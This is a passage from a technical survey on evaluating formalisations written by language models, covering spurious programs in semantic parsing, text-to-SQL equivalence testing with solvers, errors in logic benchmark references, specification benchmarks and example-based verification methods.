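To fix this, they made 30 altered tables for each question by redrawing the entries in each column. In one of these tables, the correct program returns China and the longest-time program returns Germany. They grouped the programs by their answers on all 30 tables and chose the five tables that best separated the groups. People then answered the question using each of those five tables.

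With error-free answers, five chosen tables narrowed the candidates to a single group for 32.7% of questions, against 22.6% for five random tables. But more queries help only as far as their expected answers are right, and answers from crowd workers were less reliable. They eliminated every program on 11.3% of questions and the correct group on 9%. On the remaining questions they removed 92.1% of the spurious programs. Allowing one disagreement per program reduced the 11.3% to 3%, but removed only 78% of the spurious programs.

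When Pasupat and Liang used 300 randomly altered tables instead of 30, only 5% of the programs separated from their original group. Some differences could not appear in any number of tables, because the procedure kept sorted columns sorted. For example, if a table's years are in order, a program that relies on the order of the years will always agree with one that relies on the order of the rows.

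Spurious programs are a bigger problem when the answer is only true or false. Goldman and colleagues worked with sentences such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall", which a parser must judge against a description of an image. A random program is right about half the time. The dataset pairs each sentence with four images, so they rewarded a program only if it was right on all four, which cuts that chance to about 1/16. Training on this reward alone still failed, which they attributed to both spurious programs and the difficulty of the search. They reached 82.5% accuracy only after adding 106 hand-annotated sentence templates.

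Later results on the same dataset allow a test of the independence assumption. The parser in Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, gave the right answer for 89.5% of sentence-image pairs in the hidden test set, but for all four images on only 74.0% of sentences. These figures imply that on the other 26% of sentences, where it failed on at least one image, it still got about 60% of the images right. Coin tosses would average 47% right across sets of four with at least one wrong answer. Wrong programs therefore give the right answer more often than chance, as expected if the error doesn't affect the answer for some images.

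Gupta and colleagues also tried to reduce spurious programs without adding images. They compared sentences that share a phrase, such as "yellow object above a black object", and rewarded programs that translated the phrase the same way in both. They also redesigned the programming language, because shortcuts in the old one had forced different translations of the same phrase. On the development set, the new language raised the share of sentences with four right answers from 64.8% to 73.6%, and adding the reward raised it to 75.9%.

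Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, ran all the candidate programs for a sentence on about 80 extra images, which came from related training examples and had no supplied answers for that sentence. They took the majority answer on each image and discarded programs that disagreed with it too often. In a hand-labelled sample of 30 sentences, over 99% of the programs that the filter rejected were spurious, but at the setting that worked best for training, it rejected only 40% of the spurious programs. Rejecting any program with even one disagreement removed 82% of them but made the trained parser worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that the strict filter discards too many good programs early in training.

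One of their failures shows how a vote can reject the correct program when the images leave out a relevant case. For the sentence "There are 2 black blocks", the filter removed the correct program, which checks for exactly two. The program for "at least two" agreed with the majority on all 80 images, and so did a program that only checks whether any object exists. Since every image contains objects, the majority answer must have been True each time. The images therefore included none with fewer than two black blocks, and the vote favoured programs that always return True.

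### Several databases for one query

In text-to-SQL, a model translates a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Benchmarks usually supply a reference query and one test database, and accept the model's query if both queries return the same result. Because the result can be any table, a wrong query should rarely match by chance, but it can still pass when the database lacks the rows that would expose the error. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes a query that omitted the instruction to remove duplicates and passed because the database had none. *Taming SQL Complexity* gives the example of a query that leaves out a condition on salary, which makes no difference if every employee in the test data meets the condition.

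Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, replaced the single database with a set of them. For each reference query in the Spider benchmark, they generated an average of 94 "neighbours", which are copies of the query with one change, such as > for ≥, a different number or a missing condition. They then generated 1,000 random databases and kept only those where the reference gave a different result from a neighbour that no earlier database had caught. This left an average of 42 databases per query.

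Across 21 systems tested on these databases, an average of 6.5% of a system's queries passed on the original database but failed on the larger set. The figure rose from 3.6% for the easiest questions to 11.0% for the hardest.

Their results also show that adding more random databases helps little. The original databases failed to separate about 5% of the neighbours from the reference, and that share levelled off after about 600 random databases were added. Most of the remaining neighbours were equivalent to the reference, but some were not. For example, one reference query counts dogs younger than the average age, and its neighbour counts dogs of at most the average age. The two counts differ only if a dog is exactly the average age, which almost never happens in random data. Yet a single random database gave the same verdicts on the 21 systems as the full set. The generator had mixed in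 the constants from the reference query and values close to them, so even one database contained many of the cases needed to tell queries apart.

*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) adds just one database, which a language model writes from the question and the original database's structure without seeing the reference query. A system's query must then give the same result as the reference query on both databases. This lowered the accuracy of ten systems by 2.4 to 14.1 points. The largest drop was for GPT 5.4 on the 135 problems of Spider 2.0, where its accuracy had been 40.0%.

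### Searching for a database that separates two queries

An SMT solver can search directly for a database on which two queries give different results, much like searching for a counterexample to an entailment. The tool describes a database with unknown entries, encodes both queries, and requires their results to differ. Any solution the solver finds supplies the entries. For example, if one query selects numbers above 1 and the other selects numbers above 2, a table containing only the number 2 is enough. No program can decide equivalence for every pair of SQL queries, so these tools limit the number of rows per table.

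*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) applied such a search to ten systems on 1,533 questions from the BIRD benchmark, with at most five rows per table. It checked only queries that had passed on the official test database. The top system's accuracy fell from 71.32% to 57.82%, because 207 of its queries passed the official test but differed from the reference on some other database. The other nine systems lost between 10.2 and 14.3 points, and the top system dropped to fourth place. Raising the limit from one row to two exposed many more differences, but going beyond three added little, so a tiny database is usually enough if the solver chooses its contents.

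Only some of the 207 mismatches are accidental passes, because the reference query may be wrong instead. Klopfenstein and colleagues read 50 of the top system's mismatches and attributed 26% to an error by the model and 10% to an ambiguous question. In most of the others, the reference was wrong. If the sample is typical, about 54 of the 207 are accidental passes, or 5% of the queries that the official test had accepted. The reference was also faulty in 31 of the 36 questions where all ten systems passed the official test with queries that differed from the reference.

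Another objection is that a solver may use data that could never occur to tell two queries apart. *SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein et al., 2026) therefore derives rules from the test data, such as the range of values in a column, and asks a language model which of them hold in general. When the search was limited to databases that obey those rules, the ten systems scored between 6.1 and 8.8 points lower than on the official test.

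Such limits can make the solver miss the same differences that the test data miss. One BIRD question asks about districts with an average income above 8,000 and no more than 9,000. The model's query correctly excludes 8,000, while the reference query includes it. Incomes in the test data start at 8,110, so both queries return the same result. When Tremante and colleagues restricted the search to the observed range, the solver found no difference either. It found one after the language model widened the range.

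*ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) leaves such assumptions to the user. It uses a solver to build databases that exercise each part of a query, including cases with missing values and failed matches between tables. In the paper's example, one query counts school names and another counts school codes. The counts differ only if a name is missing, because SQL skips missing values when it counts a column. A user who knows that every school has a name can tell the system, which then treats the two queries as equivalent.

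These searches are becoming faster and cover more of SQL. In *Bound to be Complete*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) encode how many times each row appears in a result instead of listing the rows in order, which gives the solver much smaller formulas. Their tool handled all 997 query pairs they derived from Spider and found a separating database for all 271 non-equivalent pairs. An earlier tool, Polygon, supported 716 pairs, 162 of them non-equivalent. When a search finds no separating database, the two queries agree on every database within the size limit, but they may still differ on a larger one.

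## The case for judging a formalisation by its answer

Judging a formalisation by its answer lets some wrong formalisations through, but it may still be the best check available. Someone who asks whether a customer is due a refund wants a correct yes or no, and the formulas are only a means of getting it.

Accidental passes don't distort an estimate of how often a system answers correctly, because they are still correct answers. If a system gets 90% of benchmark problems right and future problems resemble them, it will get about 90% of those right too, some by accident. The estimate fails when the mix of problems changes, as it would if a shop that used the refund rule without "not S" started selling mostly discounted goods.

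A program also needs little compute to compare two labels or two numbers, and it gets the same result every time. When the answer is a precise number, as in optimisation, accidental passes appear to be rare.

### Many correct encodings

Two correct formalisations of the same text can look different. The refund rule can be written as a single two-way rule or as three one-way rules. One model may write Refund(item) where another writes Entitled(customer, item). A solver check accepts all of these if they give the expected answer.

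A comparison with a *reference formalisation*, which a dataset or an expert supplies, is harder to make neutral. A solver can prove that two differently built formulas are equivalent only if they use the same symbols. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a model the reference's predicates and names, with their meanings, before it translates a sentence. The paper divides the task into choosing a vocabulary and writing formulas in it, and its comparison tests only the second part. In ordinary use a model has to do both, and a mistake in either can change the answer. Some methods for optimisation problems avoid relying on matching names by comparing the formalisations as graphs.

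Often more than one vocabulary is acceptable. In several FOLIO stories, "school events" is the name of one object, although a logician would normally use a predicate that applies to each event. Brunello and colleagues left such choices alone because they don't affect whether the reasoning is valid, and a replacement would only be another legitimate choice.

Researchers who distrust answers also accept that equivalent formalisations are valid. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) describes a system that looks for errors in optimisation models without using objective values or reference answers, but still accepts equivalent forms. The dispute is about what evidence shows that a formalisation is equivalent to a correct one.

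### Errors in the reference formulas

A reference formalisation is useful only if it is correct, and Brunello and colleagues found that many are not. They checked the validation set of FOLIO, which has 73 stories of about six sentences each and 202 conclusions to test against them, and the first 100 test sentences of MALLS, a collection in which GPT-4 wrote both the sentences and the formulas. As a control, they included 213 student answers to logic exercises. Instructors had already validated these answers with an automatic tool.

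Two reviewers, a PhD student and a research fellow, each took half of every dataset and then checked the other's half. They settled disagreements by discussion. The only model output they used was a language model's suggestions for the plain-English meanings of the symbols, which they verified by hand.

| Collection | Records | Wrong formulas | Ambiguous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO validation set | 275 | 107 (38.9%) | 45 (16.4%) |
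| MALLS sample | 100 | 36 (36%) | 48 (48%) |
| Student exercises | 213 | 0 | 18 (8.4%) |

The paper's conclusion gives somewhat higher error rates, 42.5% for FOLIO and 42% for MALLS. A story counts as wrong if any of its sentences is wrong. If each faulty story contains just one faulty sentence, about one FOLIO sentence in six is wrong.

Some of the errors in the reference formulas were misspelt symbols or missing brackets, but most were errors of meaning. One MALLS sentence says that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. The reference formula reversed the implication, so it meant that every relaxing vacation includes both. A correct translation would have failed the comparison. A FOLIO story mentions people who want to further their academic careers and educational opportunities, but the reference formula left out the opportunities.

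These errors distort scores. When Brunello and colleagues replaced the original references with corrected ones, the share of Gemma 4's FOLIO translations that counted as correct rose from 50.9% to 72.7%. Two weaker models gained 11.0 and 12.7 points. Some of these gains may come from the corrected vocabulary that the models also received.

FOLIO's expected answers were more reliable than its formulas, though some were wrong. When Brunello and colleagues ran Z3 on the original formulas, the resulting labels differed from the annotated ones 18% of the time. They attribute most of these mismatches to faulty formulas. In about 2% of cases, the expected answer relied on background knowledge that the text did not state. After correcting the formulas and adding such knowledge where the answer needed it, they changed the labels of 17 of the 202 conclusions (8.4%) and confirmed with Z3 that the new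 labels followed from the new formulas.

The same figures also show that an answer check can miss faults. The 107 faulty records affected at least 54 of the 202 conclusions, even if the faults overlapped as much as possible. If the 18% covers all the conclusions, Z3's answer differed from the annotated label on only about 36, so at least 17 conclusions received the annotated label from a formalisation with a faulty formula. The real number is probably much higher, since one faulty story affects almost three conclusions on average.

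The student exercises show that references can be reliable when people validate them carefully, but a reference is much harder to supply than an expected answer. *VeriEquivBench*, a benchmark of 2,389 programming problems, avoids reference specifications because experts have to write them, which has kept earlier datasets to a few hundred simple problems.

### Sentences with several readings

A reference formula can also express only one meaning, while the text may have several. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) gives the example "Every student read a book," which can mean that each student read some book, possibly a different one, or that they all read the same book. Both readings are legitimate, but they need different formulas.

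Clark and Katz write that up to 48% of sentences in collections of this kind have more than one legitimate reading. The figure comes from the audit by Brunello and colleagues, who found the highest share in MALLS, one of three collections, based on 100 synthetic sentences. They counted a sentence as ambiguous if, with the vocabulary fixed, a reader could defend two non-equivalent formulas. This includes fine distinctions such as whether "some pets are not mammals" requires one such pet or at least two. They note that other criteria would be just as defensible, so the share could change with a different pair of reviewers.

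Other cases matter more in practice. "Either ... or" may allow both options or only one, and "an organisation is non-profit if ..." may give one way to qualify or a full definition. For each type of ambiguity, Brunello and colleagues chose a default reading and marked the sentence so that users of the dataset can choose differently. But a model that chose another legitimate reading still fails a comparison with the default formula.

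Ambiguity favours an answer check only on queries that have the same answer under every reading. Suppose Ana and Ben are students and every student read a book. Both readings entail that Ana read a book. But if the query is whether Ana and Ben read the same book, the answer is True on one reading and Unknown on the other. Whoever wrote the expected answer has then chosen a reading, perhaps without noticing. The same thing happened with the "either ... or" premise about Michelle in ProverQA.

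### One answer or many

The main objection is that a right answer to one query is little evidence that the next will be right. In *OptArgus*, Li and colleagues therefore reject agreement on the optimal value as the main test of an optimisation program, and instead check whether the model and its code have the structure the text describes.

A defender of the answer check can reply that a wrong formalisation with the right answer matters only if it is reused for another query. If a model writes a new formalisation for every problem and the system deletes it afterwards, an error that left the answer unchanged has no further consequences.

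The reply is sound, but only for the cases that were tested. Suppose the shop keeps the refund rule without "not S" because it gave the right answer for a defective item. Anyone who returns an unopened sale item in time will then get a refund that the policy rules out, because the test did not cover that case.

A wrong formalisation can also do harm without being used for a second query, if someone reads it as the reason for the answer. With the two cancelling errors from the refund example, the shop correctly refunds a defective item, but the reason given is that the item was returned in time and was not on sale. A customer who believed that reason might not return a defective item after the time limit, even though the policy would refund it.

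This weakens the case for using a solver at all. Using one did not improve Kimi K2.5's accuracy on AR-LSAT. If nobody will read or reuse the formulas, a model that strong could just as well answer in prose, so the answer check is most defensible in the cases where formalisation adds least.

### Specifications that certify programs

Program verification is the clearest case of reuse. A *specification* states in formal terms which inputs a program must handle (the precondition) and which outputs are correct for them (the postcondition). A verifier tries to prove that the code meets the specification on every permitted input. Developers can also run a specification as a check while testing code, or replace one module with another that satisfies the same specification (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026, *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*). An error in a specification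 therefore affects every program checked against it.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with sorting. The requirement is to sort a list, but the specification says only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Like a solver, the verifier never receives the original text. The paper's benchmark includes 182 specifications in the programming language Dafny that do not match their English requirements, and by design all 182 pass verification. They show that verification can succeed despite many kinds of mismatch, but the number is not an error rate.

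When the code may be wrong, a successful proof can be the wrong result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave language models a requirement and a C program and asked for a specification. Of their 1,403 programs, 903 were incorrect, and a faithful specification should make verification fail on those. Some passed anyway, sometimes because the specification was too weak to expose the bug and sometimes because the model had copied the program's mistake into it. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem.

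In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models write faithful specifications. They asked models to write a precondition and a postcondition for each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, using Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. They had no reference specifications. Instead, they turned each model's specification into runnable code and tested whether it accepted and rejected the right cases.

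| Test case | Correct verdict | Average number per problem |
|---|---|---|
| valid input | accept | 80 |
| invalid input | reject | 21 |
| correct output for a valid input | accept | 78 |
| wrong output for a valid input | reject | 55 |

The benchmark takes its valid inputs and correct outputs from Codeforces's official tests. The cases to reject come mainly from "hacks", which are inputs that competitors write to break one another's programs. If Codeforces rules a hack invalid, the benchmark uses it as an invalid input. If the hack is valid and the attacked program gives a wrong output, the benchmark uses that output as a case the postcondition should reject.

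Each model had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem, and could run Verus, revise its work and test it on three sample cases, all of which a correct specification accepts. The first column of results below counts specifications that accept everything they should. The second column is the benchmark's score, and counts those that also reject everything they should. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the first group that wrongly accepts something.

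| Model | Accepts all valid cases | Passes all tests | Share of the first group that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% | 6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% | 12% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% | 13% |

Specifications that did not compile contributed heavily to the low scores of the last three models. GPT-5.3-Codex's main weakness was writing specifications that were too permissive. Of its specifications that accepted every valid case, a quarter also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output, and a test suite containing only known correct answers would have passed them all.

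In one such error, the postcondition should have required two whole numbers with no common factor above 1, but GPT-5.3-Codex wrote one that required only that they not both be even. It therefore accepted 3 and 6, which share the factor 3, and a program that produced such pairs could have passed verification.

In another problem, the program must pick four sticks that form the rectangle with the smallest ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a function to compare these ratios but never used it in the postcondition. Its specification therefore accepted a 9 by 15 rectangle, with a ratio of about 17.1, although the sticks also allowed a 1 by 1 square, with a ratio of 16. Kimi K2.6's postcondition required only two pairs of equal numbers, so it accepted sides of length 12 when no stick had that length.

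An omission from the precondition has the opposite effect. One problem gives several rectangles, promises that some point lies in all but at most one of them, and asks for such a point. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex both left out the promise, so their preconditions accepted three rectangles of which no two overlap, an input with no correct output. Nobody could then prove a correct program correct, because the proof would have to cover inputs that the problem rules out. The specification is therefore useless for its purpose, even though the error wouldn't cause a wrong program to be certified.

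Over-constraining also occurred in a problem about counting the points with whole-number coordinates inside a set of circles. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a long postcondition that recomputed the count incorrectly and therefore rejected the correct answer of 13 when the input was the same circle of radius 2 repeated five times.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether these failures came from not understanding the problems. They looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification but had also made a usable attempt at a Python solution. Each problem had a unique correct output for every input. The model solved 153 of them (82%) in Python. A model's ability to produce right answers is therefore weak evidence that it can state what makes an answer right.

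Running specifications on specific cases and checking the results mechanically caught errors that a model missed when reading them. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that had failed a test and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed every test. This supports part of the case for judging a formalisation by its answer.

### Where one answer is enough

Judging a formalisation by one answer is reasonable when the answer is all that anyone will use. One example is a benchmark that measures how often a system answers correctly, provided its problems resemble those the system will face. Another is a formalisation that a system writes for a single question and then deletes.

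The case for judging a formalisation by its answer does not cover one that an organisation keeps as a rule for new cases, gives to people as the reason for a decision, or uses to certify programs. These uses depend on parts of the formalisation that the original query may not have tested. Yet the tests in *Verus-SpecGym* still compare results with expected answers, and they need no reference formulas or particular encoding. They work better than a single answer because they check each specification against more than 200 cases on average, about a third of which it should reject.

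## The case for asking the formalisation more questions

Software developers test a program on many inputs, including awkward ones, because one right output doesn't show that the program works. Some researchers want to test formalisations the same way, since an error that leaves one answer unchanged will often change another.

Their work relies on six tests:

| Test | What it needs besides the formulas |
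|---|---|
| Are the premises consistent? | nothing |
| Can the solver prove both the conclusion and its negation, or neither? | at most, knowledge of how many answers the problem has |
| Does each constraint accept an example that satisfies it and reject one that violates it? | examples |
| Does removing a constraint admit situations that the text allows? | someone to compare situations with the text |
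| Does a complete solution meet every requirement? | a separate checker |
| Does the answer stay right when the data change? | new data, with answers or a checker |

A test that uses only the formulas can detect conflicts among them, but not conflicts between them and the text.

### Contradictions and missing answers

To test consistency, the solver checks the premises without any conclusion. The check misses all three errors in the refund rule when the model writes the rule as a single two-way formula, because each faulty version still gives every customer exactly one decision. It works better when the rule has several parts that can conflict, as R2 and R3 do when the model deletes "not S" from R2 alone. Even then, the solver finds the conflict only if the premises include the facts of a case where the two rules give different decisions. Discarding contradictory formalisations can also lower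 a system's score, because some of them give the expected answer. It would have lowered the score of Canoğlu and Qara's system.

If the solver can prove both a conclusion and its negation, the formalisation has the same fault. Trying to prove both is more useful when neither can be proved. Without R3, for example, the solver can't settle whether a sound item returned late gets a refund. The shop's policy gives an answer for every fully described case, so a tester can tell that a rule is missing without knowing what the answer should be.

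Draft-and-Prune applies this reasoning by discarding translations of law-school admission test (AR-LSAT) problems under which no option, or more than one, fits. Ni and colleagues also tested this filter with a single translation per problem. Without the filter, GPT-4 got 41.8% of the problems right. With it, 43.3% of problems kept their translation, and 84.1% of those had the right answer, which is 36.4% of all problems. The filter therefore removed most of the wrong answers, but also right answers to about 5% of the problems, which presumably came from contradictory or ambiguous programs.

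Sampling more translations produced answers to more problems but barely changed how often those answers were right. With 20 translations per problem, at least one passed the filter in 91.7% of problems, and 85.5% of the resulting answers were right. Ni and colleagues examined 51 problems that GPT-4 still got wrong. In 19 of them, the filter had rejected every translation. In the other 32, wrong translations passed the filter with exactly one fitting option.

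Hardware engineers met a related problem in the 1990s. In *model checking*, a program examines every possible run of a chip design and reports whether a stated property holds. The property "every request eventually receives an acknowledgement" holds even in a design that never issues a request. In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM published a method for detecting such vacuous passes. They reported that about 20% of properties typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the property, the design or the design's assumed environment. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the method to a broader class of properties in 1999. Their test replaces one part of a property with "true" or "false", whichever makes the property harder to satisfy. If the property still holds, that part did not affect the result.

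Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, apply a similar idea to mathematical statements in Lean. They replace a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and check whether the existing proof still works. If it does, the hypotheses probably contradict one another. The check exposed an error in a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integral. The source lists the zeros by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version required their real parts to increase. No such list exists, because some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none can come first. Lean accepted a proof from these impossible hypotheses, and every other method in the comparison, including two language-model judges, approved the translation.

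The replacement test needs a finished proof. Beyond Compilation, a benchmark of graduate-level mathematics, contains no proofs, so Mei and Douglas could only look for statements that a trivial proof method settles. Of the 23 statements they flagged, 10 were false alarms.

### Examples for each constraint

*Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) presents Semantic Self-Verification, a method that tests each constraint separately. The model gives one concrete example that satisfies the constraint and one that violates it, and a solver checks the constraint's formula against both.

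They illustrate it with a law-school problem about six technicians who repair radios, televisions and VCRs. One constraint is that Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A model might write "exists" where it needs "for all":

```
correct:  for all m:  not (Repairs(Stacy, m) and Repairs(Yolanda, m))
wrong:    exists m:   not (Repairs(Stacy, m) and Repairs(Yolanda, m))
```

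The wrong formula requires only that there is at least one type that Stacy and Yolanda do not both repair. In the positive example, Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions. In the negative one, both repair televisions. The solver checks each example together with the problem's basic definitions and this one constraint. It should return "sat" for the positive example and "unsat" for the negative one. Both formulas pass on the positive example. The wrong formula fails on the negative one because it allows both to repair televisions as long as they do not both repair radios.

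A filter for unique answers would have caught this error too. The task is to find the pair of technicians who could repair exactly the same types of machine. Only option C is possible under the correct formula, but A, C and D are all possible under the wrong one. However, the filter would show only that the program contains an error, while the failed example identifies which constraint is wrong.

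The system marks an answer as verified if every example gives the right result and the program is well-formed, which includes returning a single answer and containing no trivially true formulas. When an example fails and the program has not yet produced an answer, the model attempts a repair. It receives the definitions, the constraint with its English description, and the failed example, and must identify which is wrong before rewriting the code. The system allows two repairs and repeats the whole process at four levels of randomness. If nothing passes, it returns the first answer it found, marked as unverified, or falls back on prose reasoning if no program ran.

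In the refund example, a well-chosen negative example can test many cases at once, because the solver looks for any way to fill in the facts that the example leaves open:

| Example the rule should reject | Cases covered | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| a sound sale item gets a refund | 4 | "not S" omitted |
| a sound item returned late gets a refund | 4 | "or" for "and" |
| a defective item gets no refund | 8 | U required for defective items |

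The third example also exposes the two errors that cancel each other for some items, because the solver can choose an opened defective item that came back late. However, each example exposes only one of the three single errors, and Semantic Self-Verification asks for one negative example per constraint. If the model treats the whole refund policy as one constraint, that example will miss at least two of the errors. A more specific example, such as "a defective, unopened item gets no refund", would miss all three.

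Raza and Milic-Frayling tested the method with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Coverage is the share of problems with a verified answer, and precision is the share of verified answers that are correct. Some of the expected answers in the datasets were wrong, so the figures in brackets are for corrected datasets.

| Dataset | Problems | GPT-4 coverage | GPT-4 precision | GPT-3.5 coverage | GPT-3.5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
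| AR-LSAT | 230 | 21.7% | 94.0% (100%) | 0% | – |
| FOLIO | 204 | 25.0% | 98.0% (100%) | 1.5% | 100% |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering puzzles) | 300 | 43.7% | 100% | 0% | – |
| PrOntoQA | 500 | 66.0% | 100% | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| ProofWriter | 600 | 75.2% | 98.7% (100%) | 16.2% | 94.8% (95.9%) |

The corrections look sound. They affect three of the 50 verified answers on AR-LSAT, and Raza and Milic-Frayling checked them against the original exam key. Ni and colleagues later found eight wrong labels and one mismatched question in the same 230 problems. But 50 correct answers out of 50 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

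Precision also measures only answers, so it cannot reveal a verified program that is unfaithful but answers correctly. The PrOntoQA results suggest that some unfaithful programs do answer correctly, at least among the unverified ones. The system answered all 500 problems correctly but verified only 330. Raza and Milic-Frayling read a sample of failed verifications from their experiments and found an incorrect program in about three-quarters of them. If the failed verifications on PrOntoQA are similar, many of the other 170 correct answers came with an incorrect program.

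Checking with examples is somewhat more reliable than the Draft-and-Prune filter but covers far fewer problems. With GPT-4 on AR-LSAT, scored by the original labels, 94.0% of the answers verified by Semantic Self-Verification were right, against 85.5% of the answers that survived the filter. The filter gave an answer for 92% of problems, while Semantic Self-Verification verified 22%, and those may have been the easier ones.

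With GPT-3.5, five of about 121 verified answers were wrong, one in PrOntoQA and four in ProofWriter. There were three causes:

- In two cases the examples did not cover the error. In one of them, the program used a single predicate, "is kind", for both "Gary is nice" and "Gary is kind". Any rule about kind people then also applied to nice people. The example "Gary is nice but not kind" would have exposed this, but it involves two statements.
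- In one case the program and the example contained the same error. GPT-3.5 had translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both.
- In two cases the program contained a constraint that the text does not support. The method takes its list of constraints from the program, so it tests an invented constraint against its own description and has nothing to test when one is missing.

These results date from January 2025, and stronger models have since left little room for improvement on AR-LSAT. With Draft-and-Prune, GPT-5.2 scores 93.9% and Gemini 3 Flash 95.7%. Models again make many mistakes on newer benchmarks, which use longer problems.

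### Situations that the formulas allow or exclude

*HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind in Chinese. Its harder part has 100 problems, with background texts averaging about 8,700 characters. Claude Opus 5, with a code sandbox and a logic library, got the best result on that part, 57.0%. Zhang and colleagues started without an answer key, because language models had rewritten the problems to make them harder but had not solved them. The expected answers had to come from formalisations, so Zhang and colleagues needed another way to check the formalisations.

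Two agents, one running GPT-5.6 Sol and the other Claude Opus 5, formalised each problem independently. They had to cite the sentences that justified each constraint, and a program flagged any sentence that no formula covered. Two further tests compared the formulas with the text.

To find missing rules, a program generates situations that the formalisation allows and describes them in the problem's vocabulary. For each situation, a separate checker looks for a sentence in the problem that forbids it. In the refund example, a formalisation without "not S" allows a refund for a sound, unopened sale item returned in time, and the checker should find the sentence that excludes sale items.

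The program finds unsupported restrictions by removing one constraint at a time and examining the situations that become possible. If the text allows one of these situations, the constraint was too strict. Suppose the model writes the refund rule as three one-way rules and omits "not S" throughout, so that R2 becomes "W and U -> G". Removing R2 makes two new situations possible, in which a customer returns a sound, unopened item in time and gets no refund. The policy forbids this refusal when the item is not on sale but requires it when the item is on sale, so R2 was too strict.

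The same test exposes the over-constraint. If the model requires defective items to be unopened, removing R3 makes 11 new situations possible, and the policy allows four of them, all refunds for opened defective items. The test also exposes an "or" written in place of "and", since the policy allows two of the three situations that appear when R2 is removed. Splitting the rule helps, because removing a single formula for the whole rule would make 16 situations possible, and only one would reveal the missing "not S". Zhang and colleagues likewise ask for one named constraint per independent statement.

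Removing rules cannot reveal one that is missing, so the audit needs both tests. In a large problem, the checker also examines only a sample of the situations. The library also guards against contradictory premises. If no situation satisfies the premises, it returns "no" when asked whether something must be true, whereas an ordinary entailment test would return "yes".

### Checking solutions on new data

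A separate checker can also test a complete solution without reading the formalisation. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) did this for 100 combinatorial problems, including routing, packing and scheduling. GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a program for each problem. The researchers inserted each program's solution into a trusted reference model and checked whether it met all the requirements and, where relevant, was optimal. When the programs called the OR-Tools solver from Python, the checker rejected 10.7% of the solutions from GPT-5.3-Codex's programs and 12.2% of those from Gemini's.

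Wang and colleagues then examined 750 rejected solutions from the 12 problems with the most failures. Of these, 282 (38%) failed mainly because the program left out one or two requirements. The solver found an optimum for the incomplete program and reported success, so the model received no error message that could prompt a repair. All 282 came from five problems, because one faulty program can fail on many sets of data.

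The checker can also reject a sound translation. In another 270 cases (36%), the program and the reference model used different conventions for the output. In a kidney-exchange problem, for example, all three models recorded an unmatched pair as matched with itself, which the checker did not accept. Wang and colleagues count these as translation errors, but the constraints may have been right.

A checker of this kind won't detect over-constraining if the constraints still allow an acceptable plan or, in an optimisation problem, at least one best solution. The refund rule is easier to check because it decides every case. A checker that has the policy and the decisions for a day's returns will detect any refusal of an opened defective item. It will also detect each of the other two errors if the day's returns include a case which that error affects.

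Testing a formalisation on different data makes its faults more likely to show. Wang and colleagues started from a benchmark with one set of data per problem. They raised the total to 4,577, with a median of 60 per problem, and kept the 2,565 that the reference solver could settle in time. In a rehearsal-scheduling problem, all three models' programs left out requirements. The checker found that 44 of the solutions from Gemini's program broke the requirements, but only 14 from each of the other two. On at least 30 sets of data that exposed the fault in Gemini's program, each of the other two programs either broke no requirement or returned no solution, so a test on a single set could easily have missed their faults. For the refund rule, new data means new customers, and generating them at random can take a long time to produce the case that matters.

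In mathematics, a numerical calculation can replace the reference model. If a Lean statement equates two expressions, Mei and Douglas choose points from its stated domain and calculate both sides. On the Beyond Compilation benchmark, this check flagged 76 statements, including 41 that the benchmark had labelled correct, and raised no false alarms.

In many of those 41 cases, the original English was already false. One statement claims that a certain error is at most C|z|ᵐ⁺¹, with a single constant C for all m and all |z| ≤ 1. For the function eᶻ and m = 1, the error is |z|, and |z| ≤ C|z|² fails when z is close to 0. The Lean version faithfully translated this false claim. A numerical check tests whether a statement is true, so it detects a bad translation only if the translation made a true statement false. It also misses a domain that is too narrow, because it takes its test points from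 the formalisation's domain. A refund rule that covered only unopened items would also pass if the tester never tried an opened one.

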